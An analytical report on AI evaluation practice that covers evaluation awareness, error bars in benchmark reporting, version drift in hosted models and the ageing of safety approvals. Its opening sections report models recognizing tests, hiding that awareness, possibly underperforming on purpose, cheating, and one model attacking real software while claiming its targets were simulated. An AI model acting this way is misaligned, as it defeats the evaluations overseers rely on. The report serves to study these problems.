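Models now commonly recognize that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes its pre-release tests of recent models. According to 凤凰网科技's account of the findings, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test in 96% of cases in an alignment evaluation. A model can consider this without believing it or acting on it, but only the other 4% of cases could show how the model behaves when the thought doesn't arise.

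Suppose a model behaves well in all 200 independent runs of a safety test. The upper 95% bound on its rate of bad behavior is then about 1.5%. But if the model considered in 192 of those runs that it might be in a test, only 8 runs show how it behaves without that thought, and 8 clean runs give an upper bound of 31%. The 1.5% bound is right if the thought doesn't affect the model's behavior, but if the model behaves well because of it, 31% is closer to what the test has shown.

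Even in the 8 runs, the model may have suspected a test. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 didn't always say so when it was aware of being evaluated. Models may also write less when they believe someone is watching, as OpenAI found when it told agents about a monitor. The number of runs in which a model mentions a test is therefore a lower bound on the number in which it recognizes one.

Anthropic also looks inside the model for signs that it recognizes a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, internal signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice the model made. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how those choices changed, or in which direction. Readers need this information to adjust a safety score.

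A model's belief that it is being tested could bias the results in either direction. Fable 5.2 cheated less when told about a benchmark, so an ordinary test could make it look safer than it is. But a model that thinks a scenario is fake may behave worse, because it believes there are no real victims. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during a test. In replications, the model often argued, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

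They advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence of misalignment even if the model says it is in a simulation. This seems right, since the model may be using that claim as an excuse. A model's recognition that it is being tested therefore weakens a good result more than a bad one.

### Errors that nobody can yet quantify

Nobody knows how much recognizing a test changes a model's safety scores in general. peralice's experiment is one of the few direct measurements, but it took only a couple of days and used one very artificial task. It also compared runs in which the model was told about the test with ordinary runs in which it might have guessed. If Fable 5.2 suspected a test in half of the ordinary runs and cheated in 7% of those, it must have cheated in 61% of the rest to reach the overall 34%. Researchers have no reliable way to remove such a suspicion.

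A model might also hide its ability by doing badly on purpose, and its low score would look like any other. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities, and may be aware of evaluations more often, than the company believes. Evaluators also can't measure what a model would achieve with a scaffold that nobody has invented.

No general figure exists for how far models' behavior in tests differs from their behavior in use. After Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment that severe.

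An evaluator can still work out how large an unknown error would have to be to change a decision. When a model misbehaves in 1% of test runs and the limit is 3%, approval would be wrong if the true rate were more than three times the measured rate. Fable 5.2's cheating rate differed almost fivefold depending on whether one sentence was included, so a more than threefold error is plausible enough that approval shouldn't be based on the 1% alone.

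## How uncertainty goes unreported, and what a report should contain

Unlike some of the errors described above, chance error has a formula, and calculating it takes one line of arithmetic, yet most benchmark papers omit it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16.0% of the papers, or about 71, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

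### How common the omission is

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini screened out the irrelevant ones, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts then read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

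When two reviewers coded the same papers, they agreed only moderately (an average kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But even if the reviewers missed half of the papers that used statistics, about two-thirds of the sample would still not have used any. A bigger limitation is that the sample ends in 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review and the pages where developers announce new models.

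*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026) examined more recent practice in a database of about 102,000 public results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test was missing, usually the temperature or the limit on answer length. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organizations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold.

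The figures for missing settings probably exaggerate the problem. Many reasoning models have no temperature setting to report, and a database built partly from scraped leaderboards can miss details in the original source. On 180 pairs that both developers and outsiders had reported, the outsiders' entries had 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers' had 0.0%, which looks more like a gap in data collection than a sign that every developer omits them. The disagreements between organizations are harder to dismiss, because different setups probably explain many of the large ones. In the 200-item example, answer noise alone would separate two runs of the same model by more than 5 points less than 1% of the time.

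*Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (Arawjo, 2026) describes the error bars that several organizations were publishing around the middle of the year. The examples are ones Arawjo came across, not a systematic sample.

| Publisher | Error bars |
|---|---|
| METR | 95% confidence intervals, clearly labeled but very faint |
| Google DeepMind | One standard error either way, for a mathematics system |
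| Epoch AI | Standard errors, labeled in only two views of the data |
| Scale AI | An unlabeled "±", which the full leaderboard calls a "range" |
| Anthropic | "Bootstrap sampling within problems", with no statement of what the bars show |

There seems to be no comparable count for the launch pages and system cards of late 2026. One example of good practice is Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes one small gap as within the margin of error. On AA-Briefcase, Claude Fable 5.2 trailed another model by 15 Elo points, which under the standard Elo formula means losing about 52% of head-to-head comparisons. Detecting a difference this small reliably would take about 4,200 direct comparisons between the two models, so readers need to know how many there were to judge the result.

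### Common faults

Each fault below can mislead a reader even if every number is correct. The right-hand column uses models A and B, which scored 90% and 93% on the same 200 items.

| Fault | Effect in the example |
|---|---|
| No interval | B appears to be 3 points better, but its lead could plausibly be anything from −0.7 to +6.7 points |
| One standard error drawn as if it were a 95% interval | The bars are about half as wide as readers assume |
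| The best of several runs | A's best score in ten runs would average about 92% |
| A lead within the noise presented as a ranking | B takes "first place" with a *p*-value of 0.18 |
| Different settings for rival models | A change of prompt can turn B's 3-point lead into a 1-point deficit |

An error bar of one standard error either way captures the true value only about 68% of the time. If two scores are independent and equally precise and their bars just touch, chance would produce a gap that large about 16% of the time, though many readers will see a clear difference. For 95% intervals that just touch, Arawjo puts the figure at about 0.6%. Two 95% intervals can therefore overlap slightly even when the gap between the scores is significant, which is one more reason to report an interval for the gap itself.

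Anthropic's label is also a problem because resampling answers within each item normally gives the error in benchmark accuracy, not in generalized accuracy. For model A with ten answers per item, the error is 0.4 points in benchmark accuracy and 1.8 points in generalized accuracy.

Developers can also pick the best result for each item. Under pass@k, a model gets credit for an item if any of *k* attempts succeeds. If model A solves 24 of the 200 items only half the time, as assumed earlier, pass@5 raises its score from 90% to 95.6%, above model B's single-attempt score of 93%. Pass@5 is a reasonable measure if a user can easily recognize the successful attempt. It misleads when the report omits the rule or compares the result with a rival's single attempt.

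Settings affect scores even on simple tests. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that the open model gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond across different prompts and temperatures. Its scores varied about as much when the setup stayed the same. A developer that reported its own model's best score but ran a rival's model only once could gain several points without writing anything false.

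### Why evaluators leave it out

Cost is a good explanation for why tests aren't repeated, but it doesn't explain well why reports omit intervals, since a basic interval needs no extra runs. Repeating an agent test can be very expensive. At the $150 limit per project that the Center for AI Safety set for Claude Fable 5, one pass through the Remote Labor Index's 240 projects could cost $36,000, and five passes could cost $180,000, excluding grading.

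Competition may also discourage developers from reporting uncertainty, since a narrow lead is better advertising without an interval, but there is little evidence that this causes the omission. Most academic benchmark authors have no model to sell, yet 84% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed also lacked statistics. Competition probably has more influence on which benchmarks and rivals a developer chooses to show.

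The best-supported explanation is the lack of a shared norm. NIST wrote when introducing its draft guidance that consistent evaluation practices "are only beginning to emerge", and the organizations in Arawjo's examples label their error bars in several different ways. Even evaluators willing to report uncertainty have to decide what counts as the sample. If a model gives ten answers to each of 150 questions across three subjects, the sample size could be 3, 150 or 1,500, depending on the claim. Reuel and colleagues call fragmented reporting a coordination problem and doubt that another standard alone would solve it.

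Deliberate inflation seems less likely, at least on one well-known test. Epoch AI compared eight developers' GPQA Diamond scores with its own measurements, using one leading model from each developer. (For Mistral, which had published no score, it used a third party's result that the company endorsed.) None of the eight differed significantly from Epoch AI's score:

| Model | Reported score | Epoch AI's score | Epoch AI's standard error |
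|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 |

With standard errors of 2 to 3 points, this check could detect an exaggeration in a single score only if it was at least about 4 to 6 points. Across all eight results, the reported scores were 0.7 points higher on average, with a 95% interval of roughly −1.2 to +2.5 points, so large and widespread inflation is unlikely. Epoch AI's test was probably too lenient, because its standard errors allow for the choice of questions even though both sides used the same ones. A smaller error would have been appropriate. The check covers one benchmark and models released up to 2025.

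An accurate score can still support a false ranking. Grok 4's reported score is 1.8 points higher than GPT-5's, but with 198 questions, the standard error of that gap is about 3.4 points before any reduction from pairing the two models' results on each question.

### What the official guidance asks for

Two official documents set out voluntary practices for tests that a program or an AI model grades. NIST published AI 800-2 as a draft in January 2026 and took comments until March 31. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July. It builds on NIST's draft and addresses outside evaluators in particular.

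| | NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | International Network |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Confidence intervals or standard errors | Confidence intervals, credible intervals or standard errors |
| Repeated trials | A choice that trades cost against uncertainty | Several per item, within the budget |
| Records | Consider publishing results for each item; releasing transcripts is an emerging practice | Keep full logs, including the AI grader's, with the model version, code version and settings |
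| Interpretation | Make qualified claims | Out of scope |
| AI agents | Included | Largely out of scope |

According to Smith (2026) in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, NIST advises evaluators not to draw conclusions beyond a benchmark's intended scope. The International Network's document gives no advice on claims, so an evaluator could follow it completely, publish both models' intervals and still announce that B had won. The document is more useful on preparation, where it recommends a power analysis if possible and a record of every setting the evaluator tried and discarded.

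As a starting point, the International Network suggests using 70% to 80% of a benchmark's items to tune prompts and settings and only 20% to 30% for the final score, which makes the score less precise. On a 200-item benchmark, that leaves 40 to 60 items for the final score. For a model that scores 90%, the standard error rises from 2.1 points to between 3.9 and 4.7. The Network calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and evaluators with small benchmarks would usually do better to tune on a different set of similar items.

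In their comment on NIST's draft, researchers at Princeton University argue that evaluators should have to repeat each task and that nobody should present a single run as proof of reliable capability. They also want reports to include how much results vary between runs on each task and how severe the worst failures are. These requirements seem right for agents that work unsupervised, but for a large set of short questions, one run with a properly calculated confidence interval is often enough to support a claim about average accuracy.

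### Access is not evidence

In September 2026, the leaders of several frontier AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to their work. One good reason for this, given in Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), is that some incidents arise long before a model is finished, so tests of the final version can't catch them. Another is that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which no test of the model alone can measure. Apollo Research has an interest here, since it is preparing to do such work itself.

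The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) sums up the main reservation. Suppose evaluators report that they spent eleven weeks inside a company studying its monitoring of AI agents. Readers learn that the evaluators could have found problems, but not how well the monitoring works. If the evaluators also report that they planted 60 violations and the monitors caught 57, readers can calculate a detection rate of 95%, with a 95% interval of 86% to 98%, and ask whether the planted violations were realistic.

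Apollo Research accepts much of this. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it warns that the new access may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence on decisions. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or refute developers' specific safety claims and report the results publicly. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends publishing detailed reports at least once a quarter.

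Publication also depends on who controls the text. Anthropic, for example, removed evidence from METR's October assessment. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking that evaluators keep full editorial control, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and disclose their methods and the nature of their access. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that the agreements don't provide the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

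### A reporting checklist

An evaluation report should give:

- the claim that the test is meant to support, and whether it concerns only these items or a wider kind of work
- the exact system tested and the date
- the number of items, how the evaluator chose them, and any groups of related items
- the number of attempts per item, and the rule for combining them
- a 95% interval for every main score, labeled as such, with the method used
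- for each comparison, the gap with its own interval, the number of comparisons made, and the smallest gap that the test could reliably detect
- the prompts, tools and budget for every model, and how much tuning each one received
- how often the grader disagreed with people
- the number of crashes, refusals and excluded runs
- known faults in the test, and any signs that the model recognized it
- who ran and paid for the evaluation, and who could edit the report

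Few evaluations will have all of this. Bean and colleagues suggest publishing their checklist as an appendix and explaining each skipped item, which would work here too.

The 200-item comparison is easy to report badly:

> Model B sets a new state of the art with 93%, beating model A's 90%.

A better version, with invented details about the setup, would be:

> Model B answered 186 of 200 items correctly (93.0%, 95% Wilson interval 88.6% to 95.8%) and model A answered 180 (90.0%, 85.1% to 93.4%). Both models answered every item once on the same day, with the same prompt and no tools. We tuned neither model and excluded no runs. The items are unrelated, and a program graded them against fixed answers. B alone was right on 10 items and A alone on 4, so B led by 3.0 points (95% Bonett-Price interval −0.9 to +6.8). The test had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true gap of 3 points. This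 result doesn't show which model is better, or that they are equally good. We tried only one prompt, and another might change which model scores higher.

A headline is too short to include all that, but it can still be accurate, as in "A and B too close to call on a 200-item test."

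## Recording exactly which system was tested

The sample report above describes the test of models A and B in detail, but a real report also has to identify the systems well enough for someone else to find them. A product name isn't enough, because the provider of a hosted service can change any part of its configuration, from the weights to the hardware, without changing the name. The configuration also includes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions to the model that users usually don't see.

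*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) mentions two examples from 2025. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, received altered system prompts on three occasions. Faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone found the cause, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Suppose an evaluator had tested model A, which normally scores 90%, through a service where faults affected the same share of requests, and those requests were right half as often as usual. A's score would have fallen to about 83%, and the model's name alone would not have explained the drop.

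### GPT-4o and Grok

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished on Friday. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI hadn't announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle.

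In less than a week, ChatGPT ran at least three configurations called GPT-4o: the old version, the update, and the update with a new system prompt. During the rollout and the rollback, two people could have been using different configurations at the same time.

In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) write that the update invalidated earlier evaluations of the model's persona and reasoning. That seems too strong, because those results could still be right about the version that OpenAI restored a few days later. OpenAI's account of the update also covers only ChatGPT, so evaluators who used a dated version through the API may not have been affected. The main problem was that ChatGPT users couldn't tell which version they had.

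X gave all users Grok's image generation and editing features in December 2025, according to a Virginia lawsuit described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). People soon used them to make sexualized images of real people, including children. In mid-January X announced that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people into revealing clothing. It also blocked users from generating such images in places where they are illegal, and limited image creation to paying subscribers, according to *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026). What Grok would do then depended on the user's country and subscription, and on whether the new rules were working. The Washington Times (2026) noted several reports that the editing restriction wasn't yet in force.

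Ristea and Mavroudis point out that it is still unclear which version of the model produced the images and which one fixed the problem. Recording the version of the weights might not have settled this, since new filters and access rules could account for everything X announced. The boundaries of the system are also in dispute. On January 26, the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an inquiry into whether X had properly assessed the risks of building Grok into its platform. The inquiry was still open in early December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, finds that Grok has three variants and that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed it.

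### Bound and unbound claims

Ristea and Mavroudis define terms for this problem. An identifier, such as a model name, resolves to the configuration that answers when someone uses it. The context is the range of times, places and users over which someone wants to rely on a claim. An identifier *i* is stable over a context if *r*(*i*; *c*), the configuration it reaches on occasion *c*, is the same on every occasion within that context.

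A claim about a system is bound if its identifier refers to the same system throughout the context in which people will use the claim, and people can still access that system through it. Otherwise the claim is unbound. An unbound claim may be true of the system the evaluator tested, but nobody can reliably get back to that system to check. When a provider retires a model, every claim about it becomes unbound, even if the provider never altered the model.

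The same result can be bound for one purpose and unbound for another. "GPT-4o passed our test" may have been a bound claim for one account on one afternoon in April 2025, but it was unbound for ChatGPT users over the following week. The distinction matters most when a second evaluator fails to reproduce a result. If the claim is bound, either the first result was wrong or the two methods differ, but if it is unbound, the second evaluator also can't rule out a change in the system.

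### Counting backend fingerprints

Providers sometimes return information that could help identify a configuration. One of OpenAI's APIs returns a short string called a system fingerprint with each answer. The string is supposed to identify the backend configuration that produced the answer. Microsoft tells developers using its own service to monitor the same field for backend changes.

Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these fingerprints between March 11 and May 10, 2026, from six OpenAI model names. They sent the same prompt from the same account every time, with the temperature at zero and the random seed fixed, so that any differences would come from OpenAI's side.

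| Model name | Share of the commonest fingerprint | Distinct fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o, dated May 2024 | 19% | 37 |
| gpt-4o, dated November 2024 | 15% | 77 |
| gpt-4o, dated August 2024 | 10% | 129 |
| gpt-4o, undated | 10% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1, dated April 2025 | 8% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1, undated | 7% | 223 |

Even the dated names, which developers treat as fixed versions, had dozens of fingerprints or more. If an evaluator had sent 200 items to gpt-4.1 at random times over those two months, only about 14 of the responses would have had the most common fingerprint.

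Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that none of the six names is a stable reference. The data support a narrower conclusion, that the fingerprint is useless as a version number. By their definition, a reference fails when one name leads to *materially* different configurations, and a new fingerprint need not mean different behavior. OpenAI hasn't published the field's exact meaning, but a similar field is documented in vLLM, an open-source program for serving models. By default, that string combines the software version, the way the operator has split the model across chips, and a hash of the configuration. An operator who spreads the same weights over more chips therefore gets a new fingerprint. Behavior can also change while the fingerprint stays the same, because vLLM builds the string when the server starts and can't include a system prompt that an application adds to later requests.

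Comparing the answers across fingerprints would have helped to settle whether behavior changed, but Ristea and Mavroudis report only the fingerprints.

The overlaps between names are more informative. The undated name gpt-4o shared 121 fingerprints with the August 2024 version, 94% of that version's total, and none with the other two dated versions. This fits OpenAI's documentation that gpt-4o pointed to the August version at the time. The field therefore seems to carry some information about which model answered, and a lot about how OpenAI was running it. An evaluator could have used it to notice that an undated name had moved to another version. However, OpenAI has deprecated the field and left it out of its newer Responses API.

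### Four remedies

| Remedy | What it detects | Cost | Whom the evaluator must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of open weights | Any change to the weights file | Low, plus the cost of running the model | Nobody else, if the evaluator runs the model |
| Dated version | Changes that the provider releases under a new name | None | The provider |
| Hardware attestation | Any change to the software and weights it covers | High, and the provider must build it | The hardware maker, and the provider's setup |
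| Comparison of outputs | Changes that affect answers to the chosen prompts | Often under $1 per test | Nobody, unless the provider can recognize the test |

A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different one. If a developer publishes a model's weights, an evaluator can record their hash, and anyone can later confirm that they have the same file. The hash doesn't cover prompts, filters or serving software, so those need separate records. Customers also can't use it to check what a hosting company is running, because they never see the company's copy of the file.

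Dated versions are the easiest remedy for closed models, but their names can be confusing. Anthropic states in its documentation that it doesn't update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID. The ID claude-sonnet-4-6 is one fixed version, while the similar-looking claude-sonnet-4-5 is a pointer to the latest dated version of that model. In Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, short names such as "sonnet" select the newest release unless the customer specifies a version. Even a fixed version guarantees only what the provider controls and counts as part of the model. For example, the infrastructure faults of 2025 degraded Claude's answers without any new release.

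Attestation gives stronger evidence. The provider runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware that keeps the operator from secretly altering what runs there. When the system starts, the hardware records hashes of the weights and serving software and ties them to a signing key. The system signs each answer with that key. A user who checks the signature can tell whether the answer came from the configuration the evaluator tested, without seeing the weights.

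Ristea and Mavroudis recommend attestation for high-stakes regulatory decisions because it can reveal even changes that a provider is trying to hide. They acknowledge that it fails if the provider controls the whole attestation process, and that commercial use would need hardware support and a key-management system that doesn't yet exist for AI. Attestation also covers only the parts inside the protected environment, so a search tool or filter running elsewhere could change unnoticed. It isn't enough on its own, because a harmless software patch changes the hash just as a new model does, and someone has to decide whether the difference matters.

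### Comparing outputs, step by step

The fourth remedy needs no help from the provider. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compare answers from an endpoint (the address at which a provider serves a model) with answers from a reference. The reference can be a copy of the open weights or the same endpoint at an earlier date.

1. Choose about 25 prompts, and collect about ten answers to each from both the reference and the endpoint, with the same settings. Gao and colleagues used passages from Wikipedia for the model to continue and stopped each answer after 50 tokens (words or parts of words).

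2. Measure how similar two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions at which they have the same token.

3. Average this similarity over pairs from the reference, pairs from the endpoint, and mixed pairs with one answer from each. Then calculate:

distance = reference similarity + endpoint similarity − 2 × mixed similarity

4. Pool the answers, shuffle them into two new groups at random and calculate the distance again, a thousand times or more. The *p*-value is the share of shuffles with a distance at least as large as the real one.

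Suppose a prompt has a one-word answer, and the reference answers "yes" 50% of the time and the endpoint 80%. Two reference answers match 50% of the time, two endpoint answers match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and one answer from each matches 50% of the time. The distance is 0.50 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.50, or 0.18. It would be zero if both answered "yes" equally often. If each gave ten answers, with 5 "yes" from the reference and 8 from the endpoint, randomly shuffling the answers between them would produce a distance at least this large about 35% of the time, so one prompt is weak evidence of a difference. The same shift on 25 prompts would almost certainly be detected.

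In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, the test detected changes such as compressed weights and hidden watermarks with a median power of 77.4%. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models, at less than $1 each. Eleven differed from Meta's published weights, and a 5% false-alarm rate would explain only one or two of those. The result doesn't show that the 11 were worse or that anyone was dishonest.

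The choice of prompts limits which changes the test can detect. If a provider weakened a filter for questions about biological weapons, continuations of Wikipedia passages would probably look the same. An evaluator who wants to know whether a safety result still applies should include prompts from the safety test.

### When harmless differences cause alarms

Two honest companies can serve the same model differently. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) traced one apparent difference to a host that left out the space at the start of each answer. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found large distances between copies of the same model, even with a reputable host, and concluded that tests based on such distances can't be fully trusted.

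An evaluator can raise the alarm threshold to allow for harmless differences, but this may make the test useless against a host that substitutes a cheaper model for only some requests. The distance in the example is twice the square of the difference in the "yes" rate. If the host sends 10% of requests to the model that answers "yes" 80% of the time, the overall rate rises only from 50% to 53%, and the distance is 0.0018, one-hundredth of what it would be if the host sent every request to that model. A harmless default prompt that raised the rate to 55% would produce a distance of 0.005, so any threshold high enough to allow for the prompt would also miss the substitution.

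In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) set the threshold so that 16 to 18 legitimate configurations would rarely trigger an alarm. At that threshold, their adaptation of Gao and colleagues' test never detected a 10% substitution with 200 requests.

Their own method uses the claimed model's weights to score how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. Ordinary changes in settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the method adjusts for any shift across the whole batch before counting the answers that are still very surprising. For one model, it raised an alarm if there were more than 7 such answers in 200.

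The method worked fairly well. None of 26 ordinary honest endpoints triggered false alarms more than 6.9% of the time, and in 13 of 16 settings the method detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time. But it almost never detected one deployment of the model's previous release when answers were long. When Mei and colleagues omitted settings that discourage repetition from the list of legitimate configurations, the false-alarm rate for the developer's own endpoint rose to 27%. So the method depends on someone listing the harmless variations in advance. Outsiders also can't use it on closed models, because it needs the weights.

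Evaluators of closed models can compare an endpoint's current answers with its past ones, which avoids differences between hosts. Chauvin and colleagues look for prompts on which two possible first words are almost tied, because even a tiny change to the model can alter which one it produces. They checked 53 inexpensive endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in 8. A public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the host Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint a year. Some APIs also return the probability of each word, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a test that compares these probabilities directly.

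Such sensitive tests help an evaluator decide when to look more closely, but they don't show whether the change matters. The evaluator also needs to know how often they raise an alarm when nothing has changed. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, checked this by comparing two runs of the same configuration, and the result stayed below their false-alarm limit. With a hosted model, an evaluator can collect reference answers on several days and compare them across days. If those comparisons raise alarms, ordinary variation between runs is too large for the chosen threshold.

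A provider could defeat any of these tests by recognizing the prompts and adjusting its answers to them. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest publishing one set of prompts so that others can repeat the check, and keeping a second set private and changing it over time. If the private set shows a change and the public set doesn't, the provider may have adapted to the public prompts.

### The record to keep

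*Version Drift*, a newsletter article, proposes an "identity record" for every published evaluation. The example below adapts it to the test of model B, with invented entries.

| What to record | Entry for model B |
|---|---|
| Access | Developer's own API, paid business account, requests sent from Germany |
| Model | Full model ID; a fixed version according to the provider |
| Time | November 12, 2026, 14:05 to 15:10 UTC |
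| Instructions | Full system prompt and question template, with hashes |
| Settings | Temperature 1, limit of 4,000 tokens, high reasoning effort, everything else at its default |
| Tools and data sources | None |
| Filters | Provider's defaults; contents unknown |
| Provider's metadata | Request ID, model name returned and any fingerprint, for every answer |
| Test | Benchmark version 1.2, item IDs, and the exact version of the grading code |
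| Answers | All 200, unedited |
| Reference sample | Ten answers to each of 25 prompts on each of three days; ten of the prompts kept private |
| Not known | Hardware, serving software, any hidden system prompt |

If an evaluator uses a model name that can refer to different versions over time, such as "latest" or "sonnet", the record should include the version it referred to on the day of the test. An evaluator who can't publish a prompt can publish its hash, which lets others confirm later that nobody has altered the prompt. For a system that searches documents, the record should also identify the document collection and its date, since new documents can change the answers even if the model stays the same. The record also needs an entry for the test, since a corrected answer key can change the score of an unchanged system.

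Evaluators are most likely to skip the reference sample, because it doesn't affect the score. Unless the weights are public, they can't collect it after the provider changes or retires the version. Each day's 250 answers, at 50 tokens each, total 12,500 tokens, which costs little unless the model reasons at length before answering.

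## Why a one-off approval goes out of date

A complete record identifies the version of model B that an evaluator tested on November 12. A buyer who reads the report in March still has to decide whether the result applies. Anyone who relies on the old approval is assuming that:

1. the system passed a sound test
2. the system hasn't changed since
3. people still use it in the same way and for the same purposes
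4. the test still covers the risks that matter.

Modest doubts about each of these premises add up. If each has a 90% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is only 66%. If they aren't independent, it could be anywhere from 60% to 90%, depending on how much the failures overlap. If any premise is false, the old test no longer shows that the system is safe, though it may still be.

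An approval can go out of date even if the system does not change. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) treats confidence as a property of the evidence, not of the system. In its framework, an organization should act only if its confidence, given the evidence, exceeds a threshold it set beforehand according to the stakes. The evidence must also still be current, which the paper calls temporal validity. The framework is useful for raising the question of whether evidence is still current, but it includes no way to calculate how fast evidence ages.

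An approval can go out of date even if the model doesn't change, because the benchmark behind it may turn out to be flawed. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, then found that more than a quarter of its public tasks were broken, which weakened any approval that relied on those scores.

### Changes to the system

When a product gets a new version number, people can at least tell that the old result may not apply. But providers have also altered prompts and serving software without changing a product's name, which leaves people with no such warning. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". They want every finding to list the assumptions it depends on.

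Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data, changes a model's weights. The same weights hold both the model's skills and its safety training, so training it to write better contracts could also weaken its refusals. A customer who fine-tunes an approved model has a new model, which the original developer may never test.

New tools can change what a model is able to do as much as new weights can. A model that could only draft a payment can make one as soon as someone connects it to a bank account. If the evaluator tested the model only on drafting payments, the approval doesn't cover making them.

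Longer autonomy gives an agent more chances to do harm. Suppose an agent takes a harmful action in 1 of every 1,000 steps, independently. The chance of at least one harmful action is 2% in a 20-step test task and 63% in a 1,000-step job. An approval based on short tasks would badly understate the risk of the long job, even though the agent is no worse than before. Real steps aren't independent, and a supervisor may catch some mistakes, so the true figure could be much lower. It could also be higher if an early mistake leads to others.

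### Changes in use

A model's average score depends on the mix of questions it is asked. Suppose a model is right on 95% of routine questions and 70% of hard ones. If the test has nine routine questions for every hard one, the model scores 92.5% and meets a buyer's 90% requirement. Staff then learn to trust it and bring it harder questions. Once half of their questions are hard, its accuracy falls to 82.5%, below the requirement.

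More use also means more harm at the same failure rate. A system that fails seriously once in 10,000 uses will do so about every ten days at 1,000 uses a day, and about 100 times a day at a million. A company might reasonably accept a serious failure every ten days but not 100 a day.

New users may also have different aims. A pilot with 500 employees is weak evidence about a public launch, because few employees will try hard to make the system misbehave. Grok's image editing became a serious problem soon after X opened it to all users.

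### What evaluators learn later

Better elicitation can reveal abilities already present in a model's weights. On Anthropic's low-level code test, an experimental scaffold more than doubled the speed-up that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved. Extra attempts can have the same effect. If a model solves a dangerous task 5% of the time and the user can recognize success, 50 independent attempts will produce at least one solution 92% of the time. An evaluator who judged that an attacker couldn't afford 50 attempts may have to reconsider when computing gets cheaper.

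The EU's code of practice requires developers to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that match what potential misusers could do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists examples from the code, including extra computing at test time, scaffolding, tools and fine-tuning. Because the state of the art advances, an evaluation that met the standard in January could fall short of it in July.

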